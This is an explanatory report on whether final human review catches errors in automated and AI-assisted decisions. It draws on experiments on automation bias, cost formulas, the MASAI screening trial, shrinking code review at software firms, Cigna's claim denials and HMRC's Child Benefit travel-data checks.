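A reviewer may fail to notice an error, or may notice it and let it stand. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) designed an experiment in which the error was easy to notice. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with five answers, a list marking each answer correct or incorrect, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the proposed mark was too harsh. The others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the mark was too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had proposed the mark and others that an algorithm had.

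The experiment measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one. A teacher who left the given mark of 5 unchanged would be three points off. When the given mark was too harsh, teachers were 1.38 points off on average if they thought it came from a colleague and 1.58 if they thought it came from an algorithm. After adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds, the difference was 0.30 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22%. When the given mark was too lenient, the averages were 1.93 and 1.81, and the difference was not statistically significant.

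Teachers therefore ended up further from the fair mark when the error favoured the student, regardless of who was said to have made it. The AI label made a difference only when the error hurt the student. Errors of this kind are more worrying for an agency because a false benefit debt also hurts the person, although marking homework is very different from collecting debts.

Goulas and colleagues think that teachers let the harsh mark stand because they saw the algorithm as able and responsible. This explanation is less well supported than the main result, because teachers rated the source only after giving their own mark, and on average they rated the algorithm as less able than the colleague. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51 or who rated their own technological skills highly, but the differences between groups are uncertain.

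People may also correct small errors more readily than large ones. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, describes an experiment in which 292 students at ETH Zurich predicted other people's scores in a maths test from short profiles. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people, and the researchers chose almost identical estimates. 66% of students preferred the model when they had to accept the estimate unchanged, and that share rose by seven percentage points when they could adjust it.

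The students' adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust an estimate with a large error than one with a small error, and tended to change it less when they did. Being able to override the model made it more popular but did not protect against its worst mistakes. Unlike a caseworker, however, these students could not look for new facts.

### Final accuracy with and without the machine

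*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on final accuracy. It is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The effect sizes below are given as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations.

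| Combination of person and AI | Compared with | Effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All experiments | People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| All experiments | Whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | Whichever did better alone | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Tasks that create content | Whichever did better alone | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| AI better than people | AI alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
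| People better than AI | People alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

People usually did better with AI help than alone, but when the AI was more accurate than people, adding a person usually made the result worse. Experiments by Cabrera and colleagues show both patterns. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people who saw the AI's answer 69%. For accuracy to fall from 73% to 69%, people must have changed at least 5% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones. In classifying photographs of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and people with the AI 90%. People with the AI must therefore have corrected at least 63% of its errors.

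Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. If so, final human review adds least on tasks that people do poorly, which are the tasks agencies have the strongest reason to automate.

The average alone is not enough to decide the question for a particular agency. Results varied greatly between experiments, and the researchers did not compare experiments in which people had facts the AI lacked with experiments in which they didn't. Such facts helped the radiologists that Agarwal and colleagues studied.

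Trials with doctors show how much harm wrong advice can do. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT running GPT-4o, an older model. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

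Doctors who received sound AI recommendations scored 84.9% on a scale that graded their reasoning as well as their diagnosis, while those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with sound advice and 76.1% in the group with some flawed advice. If these averages cover all six cases, and both groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the second group was right in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. Consulting the AI was voluntary, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

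The trial had no group of doctors who worked without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals that also measured their accuracy without advice. Correct advice made accurate decisions much more likely, while wrong advice reduced accuracy below the unaided level. Whether doctors gain overall then depends on how often the advice is wrong and whether it is wrong in the cases they would have got right.

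### Why reviewers miss errors

Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to an answer one has been shown, can mislead people even on easy tasks. In the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people sorted images by their proportions of dark and light cells. Participants assisted by a biased AI made more errors than unassisted participants on the one type of image where its advice was misleading, but almost none on the other images.

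Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, describes a study in which paid online workers labelled text with or without an AI's suggestions. The suggestions did not make the workers faster, but did make them more confident and drew their answers towards the AI's. When researchers tested the same model against the answers people had approved, it appeared more accurate than before. A benefit agency that treats its caseworkers' final decisions as correct will likewise underestimate its software's error rate.

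Reviewers can also give a system's predictions too little weight, as the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues did. In the formula, too much trust lowers the catch rate and too little raises the wrongful-override rate. The same reviewer can make both mistakes, accepting a wrong answer that looks plausible and rejecting a right one that looks odd.

A second cause of missed errors is that people are more likely to overlook things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search for tools in images that imitated X-rayed luggage. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before reporting a find. A caseworker who has confirmed two hundred sound debts in a row is in a similar position.

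Reviewers also make omission errors, missing what the machine failed to flag. In 2004 Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues published a study of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Twenty film readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with the software's marks, and another 19 examined the same sets without them. Half of the sets contained a cancer, and the researchers had chosen an unusually large number of cancers that the software handled wrongly. The readers who had the marks found fewer of the cancers, and the gap was widest for cancers the software had failed to mark. The groups contained different people, so differences in skill may explain some of the gap.

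Computer-using agents create the same difficulty. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants used an agent to find every appetiser containing tuna on a recipe site. Five of the ten completed attempts were wrong, mostly because the agent had not scrolled down to the appetiser section. The record listed only the steps the agent had taken, so a missing step was easy to overlook.

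### When the system is wrong in 0.5% of cases

Suppose the agency improves its software so that it gets 500 of the 100,000 cases wrong (0.5%) instead of 2,000 (2%). If reviewers still catch 60% of the errors and still wrongly change 1% of the 99,500 right decisions, they correct 300 errors and add 995. This leaves 1,195 wrong decisions, more than twice as many as with no review. At this catch rate, review reduces errors only if reviewers wrongly change less than about 0.3% of the right decisions.

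This calculation assumes that reviewers behave the same way however rare errors are, but Wolfe's experiments suggest that they don't. In further experiments published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching for rare targets became more reluctant to report one, though they were no worse at telling targets from other objects. Reviewers who changed in this way would catch fewer errors but also overturn fewer correct decisions.

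Signal-detection theory gives a rough estimate of the change. In its simplest model, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 1% of correct decisions has a fixed ability to tell errors from correct decisions. Demanding more evidence before overriding lowers both rates, and demanding less raises both. The third and fourth rows of the table keep that ability fixed. The last row describes a reviewer who has stopped paying attention, so the catch rate falls without a matching fall in wrongful overrides.

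| Reviewers | Catch rate | Wrongful-override rate | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Unchanged | 60% | 1% | 300 | 995 | 1,195 |
| More reluctant to override | 40% | 0.23% | 200 | 229 | 529 |
| More reluctant still | 30% | 0.095% | 150 | 95 | 445 |
| Inattentive | 30% | 0.5% | 150 | 498 | 848 |

Reluctance to override can therefore improve final accuracy when errors are rare, even though it lowers the catch rate. But the best result in this example, from very reluctant reviewers, is only 55 fewer wrong decisions in 100,000 files than the software makes alone. If a missed error does much more harm than a wrongful override, even that reluctance may be a mistake.

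It is unclear which row best describes real officials. Wolfe's volunteers searched pictures rather than checking decisions. The other studies had error rates far above 0.5%. Between 30% and 67% of the system's answers were wrong in the studies of radiologists and agent users, and half of the flawed group's cases contained an error in the trial with doctors.

An agency can find out whether reviewers catch the system's errors by planting errors among real files, but it has to plant few enough that errors don't seem common. Adding 2,000 false debts to a queue with 500 real errors would make errors about five times as frequent, and reviewers might then catch a larger share of them than usual.

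### What has helped, and what it costs

Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the machine's answer cannot anchor on it in their first judgment. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, including having them decide before seeing it. Together, the three methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and an agency may struggle to keep staff using a procedure they dislike.

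Judging first also takes longer, because the reviewer has to do the whole task unaided before comparing answers. If deciding a case takes ten minutes and checking a finished decision takes three, the first judgement more than triples the reviewer's work. The method is better suited to difficult or serious cases than to a queue of 100,000. It also does not remove the machine's influence, since a reviewer who decided correctly can still change her mind after seeing that the system's answer differs.

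Better displays have had mixed results. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people caught the most errors with the checklist, but they took about 525 seconds per answer, compared with 390 with either of the other displays. In the third study, people who found an error took about 230 seconds with the combined display and 271 with the old one. The combined display did not help people find more errors, so the agency would save some time, but its reviewers would miss as many errors as before and be more confident.

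Explanations alone seem to do little. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to combined performance. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors who had seen a model's biased answer often kept their own answer or changed it to a worse one, and showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. The study's estimates are extremely imprecise, and an unchanged answer could have been right from the start, but the result does not support the idea that showing people a model's reasoning protects them from bad advice.

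Explanations may work better when people also learn whether their answers were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. In the typical experiment, participants handled about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

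When people had explanations but no feedback, human-AI combinations did clearly worse than the better of the person or AI alone (g = −0.31). When people had both, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but it was based on 24 results and its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. No study had varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so other differences between the experiments may explain the pattern. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary only feedback.

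This partly counters the pessimistic reading of the meta-analysis, because an experienced caseworker has handled far more than 30 files. But caseworkers learn little from experience if they never hear how their decisions turned out. A caseworker who confirms a false debt learns of the mistake only if the claimant appeals and someone tells her the outcome. Years of work without feedback could make her faster and more confident without helping her catch a larger share of errors, and she may lose some of the skill needed to decide cases unaided.

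In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had received a warning reported noticing errors in the AI's results, compared with 81.6% of those who had not. These figures don't show what share of the errors participants caught. The two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong, at 24.4% and 20.5%.

Training takes longer, and the doctors in Pakistan still missed some of the system's errors after 20 hours of it. That trial had no untrained group, so the doctors might have done worse without the course. Experience appears to help more, since the very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the inexperienced ones, but an agency cannot produce experienced staff quickly.

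Wolfe and colleagues interrupted their volunteers' search with short practice periods in which targets were common and feedback was immediate. Afterwards the volunteers missed fewer rare targets, even without feedback. The benefit agency could do the same for rare errors by giving caseworkers a short set of old files with known errors at intervals during the day. Each set would take time away from real claimants, and because the practice makes reviewers readier to override, the agency would also have to check that they were not overturning more correct decisions than wrong ones.

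## How much of the saving does review consume?

The staff time that careful review takes reduces what an agency saves by automating.

Suppose a caseworker takes 30 minutes to decide a case by hand and costs the agency £30 an hour, or £15 a case. Software decides the same case for £0.50, a saving of £14.50. If a reviewer then spends 10 minutes on the file, review costs £5 and the saving falls to £9.50. With m for the cost of manual handling, a for the cost of the automated decision and r for the cost of review,

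saving per case = m − a − r

share of the saving that review consumes = r ÷ (m − a)

In this example, review consumes 34% of the saving. If review takes 25 minutes, the agency saves only £2 a case, and at 29 minutes it saves nothing. This can happen in practice, since the radiologists Agarwal and colleagues studied took about as long with AI as without it.

### What a corrected error is worth

Review also prevents some wrong decisions, which may be worth more than it costs. Let L be the loss from one wrong decision. With e, c and f again standing for the error rate, the catch rate and the wrongful-override rate, review pays when

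r < L[ec − (1 − e)f]

The expression in brackets is the net share of cases that review corrects. With the rates in the earlier example (2%, 60% and 1%), this is 0.22%, or 220 of the 100,000 cases. Reviewing every file for 10 minutes costs £500,000, so L has to exceed about £2,270. If reviewers never overturned a correct decision, they would correct 1,200 cases for the same money, and L would have to exceed about £417.

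A faster review is not always better value. The table compares the 10-minute review with two hypothetical alternatives. In the 5-minute review, staff catch 40% of the errors and wrongly change 1% of correct decisions. In the 20-minute review, they catch 80% and wrongly change 0.2%. The last row uses the selective review described earlier, in which staff read only the 10,000 cases where the software is least confident.

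| Review | Average cost per case | Saving left per case | Net errors removed | Review pays if L exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes, every case | £2.50 | £12.00 | −180 | Never pays |
| 10 minutes, every case | £5.00 | £9.50 | 220 | £2,273 |
| 20 minutes, every case | £10.00 | £4.50 | 1,404 | £712 |
| 10 minutes, 10,000 cases | £0.50 | £14.00 | 632 | £79 |

The 20-minute review uses up 69% of the saving, but its cost per error removed is less than a third of the 10-minute review's. The 5-minute review preserves most of the saving but leaves more wrong decisions than no review. A manager who wanted every case reviewed and looked only at the cost per case would choose the 5-minute review, which is the worst of these options.

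Selective review costs the least per error removed, even if the hard cases take longer. At 25 minutes each, the 10,000 hard cases would cost £125,000 to review, and L would have to exceed about £198 to justify that cost. Extending the 10-minute review to the other 90,000 cases would cost another £450,000 and increase the number of errors, so no value of L could justify it.

More accurate software also makes each correction more expensive. If the software got only 0.5% of cases wrong, L would have to exceed about £1,667 for review to pay for itself, even if reviewers caught 60% of the errors and never overturned a right decision.

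### Fewer readings in breast screening

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's national breast screening programme. The MASAI trial, run within that programme, tested whether AI could make some of those readings unnecessary. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) reports that researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to one of two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI system marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it.

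Radiologists in the AI group did 48,444 fewer readings, a 44.2% reduction, but held 65 more meetings to settle doubtful cases, according to DocWire News' *AI Screening Accuracy in MASAI Trial Reduced Screen-Reading Time for Mammography*. At least one radiologist still read each mammogram, so the largest possible reduction was about half. Radiologists in the AI group also found 29% more cancers and recalled almost the same number of women who turned out not to have cancer (772, compared with 765 in the control group).

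To judge whether radiologists missed fewer dangerous cancers, it is better to count interval cancers than cancers found at screening, since some of the latter would never have caused harm. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18).

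The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an interval-cancer rate more than 20% above the control group's. The upper end of the confidence interval was 18% above, just inside that margin. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the result as 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for a gain in sensitivity, the share of cancers found at screening, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

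For the screening service, this result is better than any in the table, because radiologists did less work and accuracy was at least as good. The service therefore doesn't have to weigh the saving against missed cancers. However, the workload figure counts only readings and leaves out what hospitals pay for the software. Jessie Gommers, the lead author, suggests in AJMC, a managed-care journal, that radiologists could use the time for other clinical tasks, which might shorten waits for patients. The saving would then go toward faster care instead of a smaller budget.

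The trial supports dropping the second human reading of mammograms that the AI rates as low-risk. It did not test a service in which no radiologist reads them, so it provides little evidence about whether an agency could remove its only reviewer.

### Software companies that reviewed less

Programmers submit changes to shared code as pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the product. AI coding tools have made these changes much faster to write, so software companies are a good test of what happens to review when the work before it takes much less time.

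*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as created by AI.

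The total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Because volume also grew, roughly nine times as many pull requests went without human review. AI review tools covered about 84% of pull requests by the end, up from 19%.

The remaining human review also became less thorough. The share of pull requests that received a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. In terms of the cost formula, the company protected its saving by spending less on review per change.

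Review still caused delays. Pull requests labelled as AI-created took about 20% longer from first human review to completion than others by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size. Among changes on which a person commented, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the growth in volume, 114 hours at the peak and 73 hours in 2026. He and his colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by routing work around human review rather than by reviewing faster.

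The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-created changes with bug fixes than with new features. This is useful evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and opponents of routine review could cite it. But He and colleagues had no data on outages or security flaws, and poor code may take years to become expensive. AI tools also reviewed much of the code that people no longer read, so the figures don't show what would happen without any review.

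Spending on one AI tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. When software costs this much, automation saves less before the cost of review is subtracted, so review consumes a larger share of the saving.

Other companies and projects show similar signs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the review rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers wrote less than half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024, whether or not the author had used AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI in open-source projects were closed without any explicit review.

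### The gap between code written and software released

Review could also consume the saving by limiting how much work gets finished. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases by 30%.

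To explain this, Demirer and colleagues model software production as a series of stages. At each stage, developers combine the output of the previous stage with human work such as review, coordination and design. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A and people do no more work at the next, the model's estimates imply that the next stage's output is multiplied by

1 ÷ ∛(0.25 + 0.75/A³)

Autocomplete increased the number of lines of code by 228%, so A is about 3.3. The formula then predicts that developers would change 54% more files, close to the 51% the researchers measured. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%, because people would still have the same time to work on it.

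Demirer and colleagues blame "human bottlenecks", including the review of pull requests, but they did not measure time spent on review. Judging by their figures, formal review seems to explain only part of the gap. With autocomplete, lines of code rose by 228%, but pull requests opened rose by only 11%, and no colleague was due to review the work before then. Releases rose by 10%, so little of the gain was lost after pull requests were opened. With agents that work alongside the developer, pull requests rose by 65% and releases by 20%. Review may account for some of that difference, but so may testing or the decision to put more changes into each release.

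Neither study measures what share of the saving review consumes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers reached their target while human review became less common and less thorough. Demirer and colleagues show that making code easier to produce increases finished software by much less than it increases code, but they do not separate review from the other work that remains.

### The alleged 1.2-second reviews at Cigna

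The US health insurer Cigna has faced accusations of reducing review much further. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. According to ProPublica, a program called PxDx checked whether the diagnosis on a claim was on Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses for the procedure, and doctors signed the resulting denials in batches without opening patients' files.

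At the caseworker's wage in the invented example, a 1.2-second review would cost one penny and leave £14.49 of the £14.50 saving. But the reviewer would have no chance to find a fact the program had missed.

Cigna disputed the report, saying that PxDx was a simple tool for matching codes and did not use AI, that it sped up payment for common, relatively cheap tests and treatments, and that the check took place after treatment, so nobody was refused care. Patients had already received the care, but a patient whose claim Cigna denies may have to pay the bill. The 1.2-second average may also mislead if doctors approved whole batches of identical mismatches, since they would not have spent separate time on each claim. But a doctor who approves a batch has reviewed the program's rule rather than each patient's case.

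In July 2023, policyholders filed a proposed class action, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, in federal court in California, alleging that Cigna had let the program make decisions that its doctors were supposed to make. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed. At that stage, a judge decides only whether the allegations could support a claim if they were true, so the ruling did not establish that the reviews took 1.2 seconds or that Cigna broke the law.

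### When workers choose to check

An organisation can pay for a 10-minute review and still get a 10-second one, because the reviewer decides how much effort to put in. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models that choice without assuming that workers are biased or mistaken about the machine.

In their model, a worker can do a task by hand, give it to the AI and accept the result, or give it to the AI and check the result. A worker who finds an error does the task again by hand. Let p<sub>w</sub> be the chance that the worker gets the task right, p<sub>a</sub> the chance that the AI does, and φ(s) the chance that a worker who puts effort s into checking will notice an AI error. The chance of a right result from the AI route is

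p<sub>a</sub> + (1 − p<sub>a</sub>)φ(s)p<sub>w</sub>

The worker weighs this against the effort of checking and redoing the work. The organisation makes its own calculation and usually has more to gain from a correct result.

In the paper's numerical example, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A right result is worth 14 points more than a wrong one to the worker and 26 more to the organisation. If the worker is so poor at spotting AI errors that checking is never worth the effort, the choice is between doing the task by hand and accepting the AI's output unchecked. Doing it by hand raises the chance of success by ten percentage points, which is worth 1.4 points to the worker. If the manual work takes 1.3 points of effort, the worker does every task by hand. If it takes 1.5, the worker gives every task to the AI and checks none of them, so the success rate drops from 75% to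 65%.

The organisation would prefer manual work in both cases, because the extra ten percentage points are worth 2.6 points to it and it counts only 30% of the worker's effort against that gain. A small difference between two workers can therefore produce a large difference in their results, even though both behave rationally.

Better AI can make the results worse. Suppose the AI is at first right 60% of the time, and manual work takes the same worker 1.8 points of effort. Doing the task by hand is worth 2.1 points, so the worker does it. When the AI improves to 65%, manual work is worth only 1.4 points, so the worker stops, and the share of correct results falls from 75% to 65%.

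In final human review, the software always decides first, so the reviewer chooses only how carefully to check. In the model, the benefit of checking is proportional to the software's error rate. If that rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, the same checking brings a tenth of the benefit, but opening a file takes as much effort as before. A caseworker may then stop checking carefully, even without automation bias or pressure from a manager.

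The result is theoretical and assumes that workers know how often the AI is wrong and how good they are at finding its errors. The switches are sudden because the basic model treats all tasks as equally difficult. A real caseworker would probably check some kinds of files and accept the AI's output on others unchecked, so the change across a whole office would be more gradual.

The model implies two possible remedies: making checking easier and giving the worker a greater stake in the result. A penalty for missed errors would raise the stake, but in a benefit office it might also lead caseworkers to cancel genuine debts to be safe. Huang and colleagues also find that stronger incentives do not always benefit the organisation.

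### Who bears the cost

The break-even formula treats L as a single loss, but the agency and the claimant bear different parts of it. The agency pays the reviewers, the appeal staff and any compensation. The claimant goes without the money, spends hours on the telephone and may fall behind with the rent. Review also makes claimants wait longer for payments while someone reads the file.

An agency that considers only its own budget may even gain from its errors. Suppose the software wrongly demands £600 from each of 100 claimants. Twenty appeal and get their money back, and each appeal costs the agency £15 in staff time. The agency keeps £48,000 and spends £300, an average gain of £477 per false debt. Review that caught these errors would cost the agency this income in addition to the reviewers' wages.

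The two kinds of error also affect different parties. When a reviewer misses a false debt, the claimant loses. When a reviewer cancels a genuine debt, the agency does. If L<sub>1</sub> is the loss from a missed error and L<sub>2</sub> the loss from a wrongful override, review pays when

r < L<sub>1</sub>ec − L<sub>2</sub>(1 − e)f

Suppose all 100,000 cases are debts of £600. An agency that refuses to count wrongly taken money as a gain might set L<sub>1</sub> at £1,000, to cover the claimant's lost money and the hardship that follows, and L<sub>2</sub> at £600. Each review is then worth £6.12, which is more than the £5 cost of the 10-minute review. If the agency ignores the claimant's loss, L<sub>1</sub> is zero or less and no review is worth its cost, however low.

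Compensation can make the agency take the claimant's loss into account, but the amount has to be large if most errors are never discovered. If one false debt in five is discovered, the agency would have to pay about £7,400 for each of those, on top of the refund, for false debts to cost it an average of £1,000 each. ProPublica reported that Cigna had estimated in its own documents that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. If only 5% of the false debts were discovered, the payment would have to be more than £31,000. If auditors traced the faulty rule and found four false debts in five, about £1,400 would be enough.

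## What understaffed checks did to benefit claimants

Reviewing 100,000 cases at 10 minutes each takes 16,667 hours. If a caseworker works 1,500 hours a year and spends 85% of them reviewing cases, the agency needs about 13 caseworkers. If each case takes 12 minutes instead, the same 13 people finish about 83,000 in a year and leave 17,000 unread. Even if they spent every working hour on reviews, they would have 19,500 hours for work that takes 20,000.

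Cases can also wait when there are enough staff on average, because they don't arrive evenly. Take a simple queue with one reviewer, where cases arrive at random and vary randomly in length. The average wait, measured in service times (the time it takes to handle one case), is

ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)

where ρ is utilisation, the share of the reviewer's time that cases take up. At 80% utilisation the average wait is 4 service times, or 40 minutes if each review takes 10. At 95% it is 19 service times, or more than three hours.

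Thirteen caseworkers who share one queue do much better. At 85% utilisation, files wait only about two and a half minutes on average, because one of the caseworkers is usually free or nearly free. But even a large team falls behind when work arrives faster than it can do it. The backlog grows every week, and the agency has to add staff, hurry the reviews, drop part of the check or let files wait. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, dropped part of a check. New Zealand's welfare ministry let files wait, and people lost payments in the meantime.

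### Travel data and Child Benefit

HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. It estimated that it overpaid £270 million in 2024–25, or 2% of spending, because of fraud and error. Parents who move abroad usually lose their entitlement, but some don't tell HMRC, which may have no contact with a family between the first claim for a baby and the child's sixteenth birthday. To find families who had moved, HMRC compared its claims with travel records held by the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes what followed in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

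The records come mainly from passenger details that carriers send before departure, so they include people who booked a trip and then cancelled it. At first the match covered only flights, so someone who flew to France and came home by ferry seemed to have stayed abroad, as did someone who flew out of Northern Ireland and returned through Ireland across the land border. The Home Office warned HMRC that the data could not establish where a person lived and were only a starting point for enquiries.

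In a pilot between March and December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants, and the Home Office returned 4,262 who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Experienced staff then looked for signs of continuing UK employment in the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, through which employers deduct income tax from wages. This check removed 12% of the matches before HMRC contacted anyone. The check requires judgement, because a pension or a company director's pay can be weak evidence that someone lives in the UK. It cannot help self-employed people, whom PAYE does not cover.

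HMRC planned to staff the full rollout with people who had done compliance work on tax credits. They were not available in time, so HMRC used temporary staff and decided that the PAYE check was too complicated for them. At a workshop in May 2025, operations staff, analysts and policy staff moved the check to the end of the process. Nobody formally assessed the risk to claimants, and no single senior official was responsible for the project.

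HMRC told the National Audit Office that staffing was the key reason for the change, but the Treasury had earlier told an MP that HMRC left out the check "in order to streamline the process" (UK Parliament, *Child Benefit*, 2025). HMRC did not have enough people with the right experience when the work began. The Treasury also said the government had funded 180 additional counter-fraud staff in late 2024, so a lack of money was probably not the main problem.

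An annual headcount can hide this kind of shortage. If the PAYE check takes 10 minutes, about three people could have checked all the cases in the first rollout in a year. But HMRC opened 5,240 enquiries in its busiest week, and checking those that week would have taken about 36 people.

### Suspension before contact

The first rollout began in August 2025 and grew quickly from mid-September. When HMRC opened an enquiry, it suspended the family's payments at once, then wrote asking them to prove UK residence within a month. By the end of October it had done this to 23,794 claimants. A family with two children loses £44.95 for each week of suspension at 2026–27 rates.

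Other changes since the pilot made the problems worse. HMRC sent people who had travelled to European Economic Area countries an untested form with 73 questions, compared with 14 in the pilot. The match also covered absences over the previous five years instead of 12 months, which HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the rollout had begun. The longer period made HMRC more likely to question parents about time abroad before their child was born.

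HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making, because staff opened the enquiries and suspended the payments. By this account, the software only produced the matches. Without the PAYE check, the remaining early checks covered matters such as whether the claimant had died, was already under enquiry or was a crown servant working abroad. For most claimants, the travel record was apparently the only evidence of where the family lived that the person suspending the payment had. Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight include having the information needed to evaluate the decision, which these staff lacked.

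### How many of the claimants were eligible

In the pilot, HMRC found claimants ineligible in 61% of the 3,656 enquiries it opened after the PAYE check. In the rollout, HMRC opened enquiries before the check. To compare the two stages, the National Audit Office therefore counts all the matches HMRC investigated, including those the PAYE check removed. It leaves out matches HMRC removed for other reasons, so the PAYE check removed 13% of the pilot cases in the table but 12% of the original matches.

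| | Pilot | First rollout, as of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches HMRC investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| PAYE check removed | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Lost payments, then cleared by an enquiry or the PAYE check | 1,411 | 14,156 |

In the rollout, 59% of the people whose payments HMRC suspended were later cleared. The National Audit Office's press summary gives a lower figure, "over 8000" eligible claimants, which seems to leave out the 5,327 whom the PAYE check cleared.

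HMRC's explanation for the fall in the ineligible share from 54% to 38% is that, from late October, it let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without sending documents. The National Audit Office agrees that this probably lowered the standard of evidence. HMRC adds that the PAYE check it eventually used in the rollout was less thorough than the one in the pilot and favoured the claimant. Some of the 14,156 may therefore have been ineligible. The opposite error is also possible. HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, so the 9,010 could include eligible parents who never opened the letter.

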